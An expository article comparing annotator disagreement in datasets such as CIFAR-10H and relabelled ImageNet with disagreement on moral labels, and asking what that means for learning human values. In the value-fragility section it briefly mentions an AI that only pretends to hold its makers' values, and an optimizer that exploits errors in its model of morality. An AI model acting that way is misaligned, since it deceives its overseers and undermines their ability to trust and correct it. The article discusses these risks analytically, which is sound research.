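# Disagreement on perceptual and linguistic labels as a baseline for moral disagreement

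## Annotators' labels and the argument that compares them with moral judgments

Computer programs that recognise objects in photographs, or work out what a sentence implies, have mostly learned to do so from examples that people, called annotators, labelled by hand. Annotators often disagree, even on questions that look purely factual, such as which animal a photograph shows or whether one sentence follows from another. People also disagree about what is unfair or cruel. Researchers collect labels on moral questions in much the same way, so they can compare the two kinds of disagreement and ask whether moral disagreement is larger, and whether it is different in nature.

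The comparison matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence pursue what people want. Machines have learned to recognise dogs from annotators who disagreed about some of the photographs, so perhaps they can learn to recognise unfairness from people who disagree about some of the acts. That would weaken a natural reason for pessimism about alignment. People disagree about what is good, so a machine that learns from them may seem to have no settled answer to learn. The strength of the argument depends on how often annotators disagree about ordinary labels, which is the baseline, and on what causes disagreement about those labels and about moral judgments.

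### How several answers become one label

To build a labelled dataset, researchers gather items (photographs, pairs of sentences, comments from a website) and ask annotators, often recruited through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to choose a label for each item from a fixed list. The researchers then merge the answers into a single label per item, which they record as the truth. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe this as the field's longstanding practice, with a majority vote for categories and usually an average for rating scales. The practice assumes that each item has one right answer, so when annotators disagree, some of them must be wrong.

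Annotators sometimes disagree because they click the wrong button or misread the instructions, but carelessness does not explain every split. In *Scaling and Disagreements*, Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022) worked with a set of words from Twitter posts that annotators had tagged by part of speech. In one post, the word "social" could equally well be a noun or an adjective, so more care would not have settled the tag. A majority vote would still pick one, and someone using the finished dataset could not tell that the word was ambiguous.

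Suppose ten annotators tag such a word, eight as a noun and two as an adjective. The majority label is "noun", as it would be if all ten had chosen it, or only six. The makers of the dataset throw away the label distribution, or soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each option (here 0.8 and 0.2).

Replacing the annotators' split with the majority label also affects training. A program of this kind outputs a probability for each option, and its designers adjust it to reduce a penalty, commonly the cross-entropy −Σ *y* log *p*, where *y* is the target share for an option and *p* is the program's probability for it. The penalty is smallest when the program gives "noun" a probability of 0.8 if the target is the soft label, but 1.0 if the target is the majority label (1 for noun, 0 for adjective). Training on the majority label therefore pushes the program toward certainty about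 a word on which a fifth of the annotators disagreed with the majority.

A majority vote also removes any record of who dissented. Fleisig and colleagues point out that this loss is not random, since it always affects the people with the less popular opinion. They cite a finding by Prabhakaran and others that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. Many projects also set no limit on how many items one person may label, so a dataset can reflect the habits of the few people who labeled the most. Partly in response to such complaints, a growing body of research keeps each annotator's answer.

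Developers now use the same procedure to train chatbots. They show people two answers from a chatbot, ask which is better, and train the system on the choices, which are collected in a preference dataset. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or merge several annotators' choices into one. They also report an analysis by Zhang and others of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like pure error. Much of the disagreement is about length or tone rather than morality. But "better" is an evaluative word, and a majority vote treats disagreement about which answer is better the same way it treats disagreement about whether a word is a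 noun.

### Measuring agreement

The split of eight to two can also serve to define the usual measures. Ten annotators form 45 pairs. The eight who said "noun" make 28 agreeing pairs among themselves and the two who said "adjective" make one more, so raw agreement, the share of pairs who gave the same label, is 29/45, or 0.64. Entropy describes how spread out the label distribution is, in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72

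Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, and with two options it reaches its maximum of 1 at an even split.

| Split among ten annotators | Majority label | Raw agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | noun | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | noun | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 8 to 2 | noun | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 6 to 4 | noun | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Both measures react strongly to a few dissenters. If nine of ten annotators agree and the tenth presses the wrong key, raw agreement is 0.80. A score of 0.64 can look like a badly divided group even when four in five people gave the same answer. For a whole dataset, researchers average raw agreement over the items. Uma and colleagues report an average of 0.73 for the Twitter words, so two annotators gave the same word the same part of speech a little less than three times in four, even though textbooks cover parts of speech.

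Raw agreement has a well-known defect. Annotators who answered at random would still agree some of the time, and they would agree often if one label were much commoner than the rest. Kappa is the standard correction. In the version for many annotators, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss devised, it is

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the average raw agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, which one gets by squaring each label's overall share of the answers and adding up the squares. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Take a dataset with two labels and raw agreement of 0.90. If annotators used the labels equally often, *P*ₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If they used one label 90% of the time, *P*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44, although the annotators agreed exactly as often as before. Anybody who compares photographs of ten equally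 common objects with, say, comments of which only a few are offensive has to keep this in mind, because part of any gap in kappa may come from the mix of items. Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, also copes with items that some annotators skipped, and on a rating scale it can count 1 against 5 as a worse disagreement than 4 against 5.

None of these numbers shows why people disagreed. The figure would be 0.64 whether two annotators misclicked or held a considered minority view.

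### The worry that value is fragile

Much of the interest in moral labels comes from a worry, held by some writers on AI, that a small error in what a machine learns about human values could be ruinous. The best-known statement of this worry is *Value is Fragile* (2009), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines a mind with nearly all of human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing for ever. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He writes, "A single blow and all value shatters", but adds that not every blow would do so.

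The comparison with factual labels bears differently on two claims, that value is complex and that it is fragile. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, explains the first to mean that an AI would need a large amount of information in its goals to do right without consulting human beings again, because no short rule would be enough. Fragility is the further claim that near misses are disastrous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines it more carefully as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization, that is, when something very powerful pushes each of them as far as it will go.

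Yudkowsky's boredom example doesn't involve disagreement among people, but such disagreement makes the worry worse. A machine that learned the majority label for every moral question would have a slightly wrong copy of the values of everyone who had ever been in the minority. Carlsmith's claim, as worded, also applies to people, so two neighbours whose values differ a little would want importantly different futures if each had unlimited power. A reader who doubts this about the neighbours has some reason to doubt it about the machine.

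Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human values are a region and not a single point, since people would probably still differ after long reflection. A future controlled by an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by some other human. The case for AI risk therefore has to show that an AI's copy of human values will be too far off, not just imperfect, and nobody knows how far is too far.

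Grace argues that the error might be small by comparing human values to faces. One could call the human face fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, she writes, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet programs that learn to generate portraits from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory may leave it out, just as a person listing human values may forget boredom. Her earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, similarly contrasts describing human flourishing by hand with letting a machine learn it from many scenarios. If AI learned her values as well as it has learned what faces look like, she thinks it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

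Grace qualifies this, since a limited number of examples leaves some error, and training might produce a system that only pretends to have the values its makers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything. A commenter under the earlier post raised a different problem, that a system trying to score as high as possible on its own model of morality will look for and exploit the model's mistakes. A portrait generator has no such incentive, since its designers ask it only for typical faces. The comparison with factual labels does not help with this problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed about morality.

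Faces are also about the easiest case Grace could have chosen, because hardly anyone disputes what a face looks like. To apply to moral disagreement, the analogy has to cover categories that people dispute.

The Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala approached the question from psychology. In the abstract of a 2015 workshop paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted when he was an associate there, he holds that nobody can give concepts such as well-being or rights an explicit formal definition, but that a machine might still acquire them. The human brain seems to form its concepts by a fairly small set of rules, so a machine that worked by similar rules might arrive at similar concepts. That April, *Concept Safety* (Sotala 2015) developed the idea by considering how to produce similar "concept spaces" in people and machines. Sotala suggested that when a person gives feedback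 about which actions are instances of a concept, the feedback implies a way of seeing the world that the machine could learn. This is easy to picture with one teacher, but if ten teachers split eight to two, it is less clear that there is a single way of seeing to learn. Sotala's workshop abstract also lists the social nature of concepts as a difficulty.

### The comparison argument

From these pieces one can reconstruct an argument about disagreement itself:

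1. People disagree about factual labels too.
2. Machines learn those categories well all the same.
3. Moral disagreement differs from disagreement about factual labels only in degree.

Therefore, disagreement alone does not show that machines cannot learn moral concepts.

The argument is a reconstruction. Grace and Sotala compare learning values to learning other concepts, but neither argues from disagreement among annotators, and the literature on annotators is mostly about how to build better datasets. The conclusion is also modest, since it leaves open whether a machine that had learned a moral concept would act on it, and whether moral concepts are hard to learn for some other reason.

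Premise 1 is the safest. Fleisig and colleagues collect cases in which annotators disagree on tasks that seem clear-cut. In image labelling, for example, people in different regions use different names for the same object, or annotators cannot decide whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

Premise 2 is less safe than it sounds, because it depends on what "well" means. Researchers usually grade a program by how often it matches the majority label, and Fleisig and colleagues note that this is true even of most work that sets out to respect disagreement. A high score therefore shows that the program has learned what most annotators say. That is nearly always good enough for dogs, but people's disagreement about moral questions is partly about whether the majority's answer is the right one to learn.

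The argument depends on premise 3, and so on what "in degree" and "in kind" would mean. Suppose two items each divide ten annotators eight to two. One is a blurred photograph, to be labelled "cat" or "dog". The other describes a woman who secretly reads her elderly father's letters to find out whether somebody is swindling him, to be labelled "acceptable" or "wrong". Both items have a raw agreement of 0.64 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. They differ in degree if slips, missing detail and vague borders between the options cause both splits, perhaps to a greater extent for the moral item. In that case, some of the dissenters would probably change their answers if asked again a week later, and a sharper photograph or a fuller story would probably lead most of the ten to agree.

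The moral split differs in kind from the split over the photograph if it has a source that the photograph case lacks. The same two people might call the act wrong every time, know everything the other eight know, and have reasons that the eight understand and reject. The two sides might be disputing what "wrong" ought to cover, as philosophers say of essentially contested concepts, or there might be no fact for either side to have missed. An experiment can settle whether the dissenters answer consistently, but not whether there is a fact to miss.

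There is little evidence on whether moral disagreement differs in its internal structure from perceptual and linguistic disagreement, and it points both ways. Fleisig and colleagues conclude from the variety of causes of disagreement that there is no clear set of tasks free of subjectivity, which suggests a continuum. Uma and colleagues found something more like a boundary. They tried a training method in which the program learns how confident to be on each item, so that it is penalized less where the target label is arbitrary. The method helped on data where the options overlapped and annotators picked among them more or less at random. It failed on judgments of whether a text was misogynistic, where the answer depends on who is judging, and the results for linguistic ambiguity fell somewhere in between. This is at most weak evidence of a boundary, because it comes from one method and a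 single dataset represented all subjective judgment.

Premise 3 is also not quite what the conclusion needs. A difference only in degree could still defeat the argument, because if annotators split evenly on every moral item, the labels would contain no information about which answer to give, whatever caused the split. The argument therefore requires the amount of moral disagreement to be near the range in which machines have already learned successfully, which is a quantitative question. A difference in kind need not stop a machine from learning. It could learn that eight people in ten accept the daughter's conduct, or learn what each camp means by "wrong" and keep the two meanings apart, though it could not learn from the labels which camp to side with.

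## Disagreement about small, blurry photographs: CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs that researchers use to compare image-recognition programs. Each photograph has a single label, one of ten categories (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so an animal can be little more than a blur.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, asked how people's answers spread over the ten categories and whether programs would learn better from that spread than from the stored label. They collected votes on the 10,000 test-set pictures, which researchers normally reserve for grading programs, and called these votes CIFAR-10H.

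### How the researchers collected the votes

Participants on Mechanical Turk saw a picture with the ten labels around it and clicked one. The researchers asked them to be quick and accurate but set no time limit. They shuffled the label positions between participants, so a habit of clicking in one corner would not favour one category. After some practice, each person labelled 200 pictures, 20 from each category. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped anyone who scored below 75% on these checks.

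Only 14 of the 2,571 participants failed. The other 2,557 gave 200 answers each, for a total of 511,400 judgments. Each picture received 47 to 63 judgments, with an average of 51. A session paid $1.50 and took about 15 minutes, so people spent four or five seconds on each picture.

The ten labels did not include "can't tell", so people who could not make out what a picture showed had to guess. Annotators also did not label the same pictures again on another day, so we cannot tell how much of the variation in votes is within-person variation (the same annotator changing their answer) and how much is between-person disagreement (annotators who would each stand by a different answer).

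### How the votes spread

Singh and Pakrashi (2026) analysed the released votes in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* and found that annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of the pictures. This need not mean they disagreed much, because one stray click among 51 is enough to break unanimity. If every annotator dissented at random on 2% of the pictures, the chance that all 51 agreed on a given picture would be 0.98⁵¹, or 0.36, almost exactly the observed share.

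The same sum can be used to compare datasets with different numbers of votes. Singh and Pakrashi also analysed FER+, a set of small grey photographs of faces that annotators sorted by emotion. Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, studied CIFAR-10H alongside satellite photographs that trained experts had sorted into climate zones.

| Dataset | Votes per picture | Pictures with a unanimous vote | Average dissent needed to explain this |
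|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | about 51 | 35.7% | 2.0% |
| Satellite photographs | 11 | 77.2% | 2.3% |
| FER+ (emotions in faces) | up to 10 | 28.0% | 12% |

The satellite experts labelled a far larger share of images unanimously than the CIFAR-10H labellers did, mostly because only 11 people labelled each satellite image, compared with 51 for each CIFAR-10H image. People do disagree more about the faces, perhaps because emotions are harder to define than animals or vehicles, though the faces are also hard to see at 48 by 48 pixels.

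The last column gives a minimum for the average rate of dissent, because it assumes that dissent is spread evenly across all pictures. If most dissent falls on a few pictures, the average has to be higher to leave the same number of pictures with unanimous labels. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the pictures account for most of the uncertainty, so the true average for CIFAR-10H is above 2%.

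In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) score each picture by adding the share of annotators who rejected the stored label to the share who chose the most popular alternative. The score is 0 if everyone chose the stored label and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. More than 80% of the pictures score below 0.1, and the average score is also below 0.1. The share of annotators who rejected the stored label can't exceed the score, so on average fewer than one in ten votes went against that label.

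Average agreement with the stored label is therefore between 90% and about 98%, which implies raw agreement above 0.8. The ten categories are about equally common, so chance agreement is about 0.1 and kappa is at least about 0.78. By comparison, raw agreement on the Twitter words was 0.73.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) finds that the most common human vote differs from the stored label on only 0.8% of the pictures, or about 80. This is a much lower rate of apparent error than in ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Zhang and Evans write that some 400 pictures, with scores above 1.2, appear to be mislabelled. That number must be a mistake, because they also report that only about 2% of the pictures, or 200, score above 0.7.

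Guo treats the most common vote as the truth, which is reasonable for most pictures but risky for the blurriest, where the crowd may be wrong and the original label right. People who cannot make out a picture do not always guess evenly among the categories. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which describes a separate set of human labels for CIFAR-10, reports that workers chose "automobile" more readily than "truck" and "horse" more readily than "deer". One explanation is that people choose the more familiar category when in doubt. If so, a majority vote would not remove the error, however many people voted. The effect on CIFAR-10H is small. When Hechinger and colleagues sorted the pictures by majority vote, each category had between 981 and 1,015 pictures, compared with 1,000 originally.

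When annotators disagree about an image, the second most popular label is usually for something similar to the first. Singh and Pakrashi give the examples of deer and horse, and cat and dog. Hechinger and colleagues estimated which categories tend to receive votes for the same image and found a clear separation between animals and vehicles, as one would expect if annotators could see roughly what was in the picture but not the details.

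### Three pictures

One of the pictures that Hechinger and colleagues show has the stored label "frog". All but two annotators said "frog"; one of the others said "horse" and the other "deer". With 51 votes, raw agreement would be 0.92 and entropy about 0.28 bits. It is hard to know whether the two dissenters saw a different animal or clicked the wrong button.

In a second picture, stored as a cat, the votes split much more, though the majority still said "cat". In a third, stored as a deer, the votes scattered over almost every category, and the annotators did not recover the stored label. If the votes had been spread evenly over all ten categories, entropy would have reached its maximum of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

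Hechinger and colleagues attribute such cases to the size and quality of the pictures. The annotators agreed on what a deer is, and presumably almost all of them would have said "deer" if they had seen a sharp photograph of the same animal. Their disagreement comes from poor evidence, so the remedy is a better photograph.

### Why the researchers chose blurry pictures

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are hard to see. They explain that people make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly distinct categories that a modest number of answers per picture would contain almost no usable signal, whereas low resolution produces variation. They also chose it because it includes pictures close to the border between two categories, which the makers of more carefully curated collections tend to remove. Another reason was that the test set was small enough to label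 in full, and researchers were still building their best programs on CIFAR-10.

The level of disagreement in CIFAR-10H is therefore partly a design choice. Annotators would probably have agreed on nearly everything if the pictures had been ten times as wide, and on much less if they had been half as wide. The choice of categories also kept disagreement down, because ten categories that barely overlap are easier to tell apart than ten breeds of dog. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) describes the tasks in CIFAR-10H as seemingly easy, with few disagreements as a result.

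This limits what the dataset can contribute to the comparison argument. It supports the premise that people disagree about factual labels. But blurring photographs enough could match almost any level of moral disagreement, so similar scores on photographs and moral items would not show that the disagreements have similar causes. A photograph also has a correct label that does not depend on the votes, because the camera was pointing at a particular animal. Most of the people who labelled the picture with scattered votes were wrong about that animal, and they would probably have accepted the correction.

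### Training on the spread of votes

The training experiment bears on another premise of the argument, that machines learn well from annotators who disagree. Training aims to keep a program's average penalty small on pictures it has not seen. The expected penalty for one picture is the sum, over the ten categories, of the penalty for each label multiplied by the probability that the label is right. Training on the majority label alone assumes that every other label has a probability of zero, which is nearly true for the frog but clearly false for the deer.

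Peterson and colleagues therefore used the annotators' shares as estimates of the probabilities. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the expected loss over *m* pictures becomes the average cross-entropy between the annotators' distribution and the program's:

−(1/*m*) Σⱼ Σ꜀ *p*ₕᵤₘ(*c* | *x*ⱼ) log *p*_θ(*c* | *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ⱼ is a picture, *c* is a category, *p*ₕᵤₘ is the share of annotators who chose that category, and *p*_θ is the program's probability for it.

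Suppose 80% of annotators call a picture a cat and 20% call it a dog. One program gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. Another gives "cat" 0.8, "truck" 0.19 and "dog" 0.01. If the target is the majority label, only the probability of "cat" counts, so both programs get the same penalty of 0.22 (with natural logarithms). If the target is the soft label, the first program's penalty is 0.50 and the second's is 1.10. Training on the soft label therefore pushes the program to treat this cat as looking a bit like a dog and nothing like a truck.

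Only the test pictures in CIFAR-10 had human votes, so the researchers trained on those, 9,000 at a time, and tested on the 50,000 pictures normally used for training. They used eight designs of convolutional neural network, then the standard kind of image-recognition program, and trained each design once on the soft labels and once on the stored labels. They also tested the networks on sets of pictures increasingly unlike the ones used for training. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, contained shrunken photographs of related but different things, such as gazelles under "deer" and zebras under "horse".

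| Test pictures | Measure | Trained on stored labels | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-Far | accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | cross-entropy (lower is better) | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose by one and two percentage points. Cross-entropy fell by more, 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far, even though the researchers measured it here against the stored labels, not the votes. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second guesses also matched people's second choices about 5% better.

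These results date from 2019 and come from networks trained on only 9,000 pictures. Singh and Pakrashi used networks pretrained on other images, and two small ones of the same design reached 93% and 95% on the CIFAR-10 test set with ordinary single labels. So networks can reach most of their accuracy on these categories without any record of disagreement, and the minority votes mainly improve how well a program's confidence matches its accuracy.

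A second experiment in the 2019 study tested whether human votes worked better than other ways of softening the labels. The researchers trained the networks on the full 50,000 pictures, then trained them further on the test pictures with different kinds of label. For the VGG design, cross-entropy against the votes on unseen pictures (lower is better) was 0.54 after further training on stored labels and 0.47 with mixup, a method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels. It was 0.42 when every cat received the same average label for cats, and 0.34 when each picture had its own soft label. Much of the useful information is therefore general (cats look like dogs), but some of it concerns the particular photograph. The advantage of soft labels is less reliable on fresh pictures graded against their stored labels, where mixup did better than soft labels for at least one of the eight designs.

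The researchers also showed the network one label at a time, drawn at random in proportion to the votes. VGG scored 0.35, practically the same as with the soft label. A network can thus learn the spread of opinion from single, conflicting answers, without anyone settling the disagreement first.

Finally, the researchers tested the networks against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to fool the program. After a simple attack, networks trained on human labels had roughly half the cross-entropy of those trained on ordinary labels, and five of the eight designs were more accurate with human labels. A stronger, repeated attack reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human labels.

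### Later uses of the votes

Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H to study why programs remain so easy to fool. The pictures that the most attack-resistant programs got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23 on their measure of uncertainty, roughly twice the average for the whole set or more. When one such program skipped the 2% of pictures that divided people most, its ordinary accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and its accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. So programs tend to fail where people disagree, but the disputed pictures explain only a small part of the failures.

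Singh and Pakrashi tested whether neural networks are uncertain about the same pictures that people disagree on. They trained eight networks on CIFAR-10's single labels and found that all eight agreed on 83.5% of the test pictures, including 50.4% on which the human annotators were divided. They call these a critical failure case, in which people see an ambiguity that the networks do not register, but that is too strong, because a picture counts as divided if just one person out of 51 dissented. Eight people who each dissented 2% of the time would also be unanimous on about 85% of the pictures. Their other result, which does not depend on unanimity, is that the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes was only 0.24 to 0.55 across CIFAR-10H and FER+. A network trained on single labels therefore reflects some of the pattern of human doubt but misses a good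 deal of it.

Others have used the votes to test methods. Guo treated the most common vote as the correct answer when checking whether benchmarks that keep only the pictures programs get wrong also collect wrong labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) includes CIFAR-10H in its experiments comparing keeping all the labels with keeping only the majority vote. It proves that, under its assumptions, getting accurate probabilities from a program trained only on majority votes becomes harder as the number of annotators grows.

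When 80% of people click "cat" and 20% click "dog", each of them might be 80% sure of a cat, or there might be two groups who are each quite certain. A single click per person cannot distinguish these cases. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), another follow-up, tried to distinguish them using the 886 pictures whose CIFAR-10H labels had the highest entropy. Participants gave probabilities for the labels they found most likely and named those they thought impossible. The researchers never excluded anyone for low accuracy alone, because doing so would have meant assuming that the stored labels were correct.

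## What relabelling ImageNet showed about wrong and disputed labels

In CIFAR-10H, people disagreed mostly because they could not see the animal clearly. ImageNet is a better test of what happens when they can, because its photographs are much sharper. But each label comes from a list of 1,000 categories, or classes. More than a tenth of these are dog breeds, and others include several members of the weasel family and the space bar of a computer keyboard.

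The version of ImageNet that researchers use dates from 2012. It has over a million photographs to train programs and a validation set of 50,000 to grade them. Since 2020, several teams have relabelled all or part of the validation set. They found many wrong labels but disagreed with one another about which labels were wrong.

### Where the original labels came from

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how ImageNet was built. Its makers took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and gathered pictures for each class from the web, mostly through searches. Mechanical Turk workers then saw a picture with the WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia, and said whether the object was there, without being offered any alternative labels.

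A check of this kind lets plausible mistakes through. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Either label might pass if it were the only one offered. Guo similarly asked a volunteer whether given labels were correct for photographs, including some for which the answer was already known. Among these, the volunteer accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels and rejected none of the right ones. This was one person and very few photographs, but the errors are in the direction one would expect from someone giving labels the benefit of the doubt.

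The procedure also gives each photograph only one label, even when it shows several objects. A picture found by searching for "mouse" keeps that label even if a keyboard, a monitor and a desk take up more of the frame, so its label depends on the search term.

Some photographs turned up in two searches. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that 797 validation photographs also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, each with a different label. ImageNet's makers had evidently removed duplicates within classes but not between them. Another team had already listed all the acceptable labels for some of these photographs, and the training label was acceptable in 219 of 331 cases. Two people could therefore confirm different labels for the same picture and often both be right.

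### Four relabellings

Beyer and colleagues could not ask people to choose among 1,000 classes, so they had image-recognition programs suggest candidates. They started with 19 programs and asked five computer-vision experts to label 256 photographs by hand. They then kept six programs whose suggestions covered 97.1% of the labels the experts thought right, which cut the average number of suggestions per photograph from 13 to 7.4.

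When all six programs agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review. This left 24,889 photographs, about half the validation set. Five annotators looked at each of these with up to eight candidate labels at a time. For each label, they answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was not, and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers merged the answers with a statistical method that estimates how error-prone each annotator is. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth annotator's answer, because people without training often cannot tell species apart.

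The relabelling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The other 3,163 were discarded because no label survived for them. The original label was among the accepted ones for 90.0% of the remaining photographs. Two of the best programs of 2020 did slightly better, at about 90.5%, although they had trained on ImageNet labels from the same faulty procedure. This gives some support to the premise that machines learn well from imperfect annotators, since errors in different directions can cancel out.

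However, the programs had also learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's labelling procedure tended to record. For example, photographs of desktop computers nearly always show a monitor and a keyboard too. A program that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label for this class about 30% of the time, but two leading programs matched it 71% of the time.

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to find suspicious labels and asked people to check only those. The program estimates how often photographs of one class are given the label of another, then flags photographs whose label it rates much less likely than some alternative. It flagged 5,440. Five Mechanical Turk annotators looked at each one and said whether it matched the original label, the program's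 suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as an error when fewer than three of the five chose it, which gave 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set.

| What most of the five annotators chose | Photographs |
|---|---|
| The program's suggestion | 1,428 |
| Both labels | 597 |
| Neither label | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

Only the last row shows disagreement among the annotators. In the 597 photographs that showed both objects, the original label was correct but incomplete. Without those photographs, the rate falls to 4.6%.

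The figure is also too low because nobody had checked the 89% of photographs that the program did not flag. Northcutt and colleagues therefore had expert reviewers examine 1,934 photographs, both flagged and unflagged. The reviewers spent about 67 seconds on each, compared with five for the Mechanical Turk annotators. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged photographs, and the researchers estimate from this that nearly 20% of all the labels are wrong. But in more than half of those unflagged cases, both labels were right. If only labels for things that are not in the photograph count as wrong, the estimate from the same data is about 9%.

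At least two reviewers looked at each photograph, and they agreed on 77% before any discussion. All the reviewers then went through the rest together and settled on one answer for each. The program had flagged almost half of the photographs they reviewed, so agreement on a typical photograph would be higher.

Vasudevan and four colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong image classifier made on 20,000 validation photographs. These were answers missing from the lists of acceptable labels that a team led by Vaishaal Shankar had already compiled. For 221 photographs, the classifier had given a label that nobody had judged before. All five researchers voted on each of these, and when they disagreed, the minority argued its case before a final vote. They decided that in 140 of the 221 cases the classifier was right or the recorded label was wrong. Of all 676 cases, they stopped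 counting 298 (44%) as errors, including some they thought unclear.

In one case, the program had answered "taxi" for a car whose only sign of being a taxi was its yellow paint. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found that the city's taxis were the same model and had the same licence plate design. They report that a single reviewer quite often changed the outcome by noticing evidence the others had missed, so at least in those cases, discussion worked by sharing information.

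On a subset of 1,000 photographs, the best program then scored 98.6% and the best human labeller 97.4%. The person scored slightly higher on objects and three percentage points lower on living things. The comparison slightly favours the programs, because the reviewers had rechecked programs' answers to see whether they should count as correct. Guo's later results are consistent with the 44% figure. Of the photographs that 66 programs all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects.

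The most thorough relabelling is ReImageNet, which a group in Prague released in August 2026 (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*). The group recruited and trained seven annotators, who labelled the validation set from scratch. Each annotator worked through groups of related classes and drew a box around every object that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. Programs suggested boxes and labels, which the annotators could ignore.

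The group found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the photographs have several valid labels, and 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 classes. The 12% consists of 1,886 photographs with no valid label (the 3.8%), 2,763 with one valid label that is not the original, and 1,387 with several valid labels that do not include the original.

Even these annotators needed correcting. In an earlier trial on difficult photographs, the group showed them the answers of GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, wherever they differed from their own. About half the time, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to theirs. They are now reviewing the whole set again with suggestions from similar models, and the group expects only minor changes.

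### How far the relabellers agree

The teams' estimates of how many photographs have several valid labels differ by a factor of three. The table also includes 2020 work by Shankar's team and by a team led by Dimitris Tsipras.

| Relabelling | Photographs covered | Several valid labels | Labels the annotators considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 (flagged) | 11.0% | The original and one suggestion |
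| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% | Suggestions from six programs |
| Shankar's team | 20,000 | 18.3% | Predictions of 70 programs |
| Tsipras's team | 10,000 | 21.6% | Predictions of a group of programs |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 33.3% | Any of the 1,000 classes |

Most of this spread probably comes from differences in method. Northcutt and colleagues' annotators saw only suspicious photographs and could report at most one extra label. Beyer and colleagues showed annotators only half the validation set, so the other photographs kept a single label even if they contained several things. About 29% of the photographs their annotators saw had several labels, close to ReImageNet's figure.

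The teams also disagree about individual photographs. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier relabellings and found that more than one team had reviewed 57.2% of the validation set. Only 33% of the images in the whole set had identical labels from every team that had reviewed them.

Requiring identical lists of labels is a strict test when a photograph shows six objects. Guo used a simpler one, checking how often ReImageNet and the relabelling by Beyer and colleagues agree on whether the original label is correct. They agree on 86% of 48,912 photographs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.4 because both count most of the original labels as correct.

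| | Wrong by Beyer and colleagues | Right by Beyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by ReImageNet | 3,008 | 2,402 |
| Right by ReImageNet | 4,448 | 39,054 |

Of the 9,858 labels that are wrong according to at least one relabelling, fewer than a third are wrong according to both. Someone deleting ImageNet's wrong labels would delete a very different set depending on which team they trusted.

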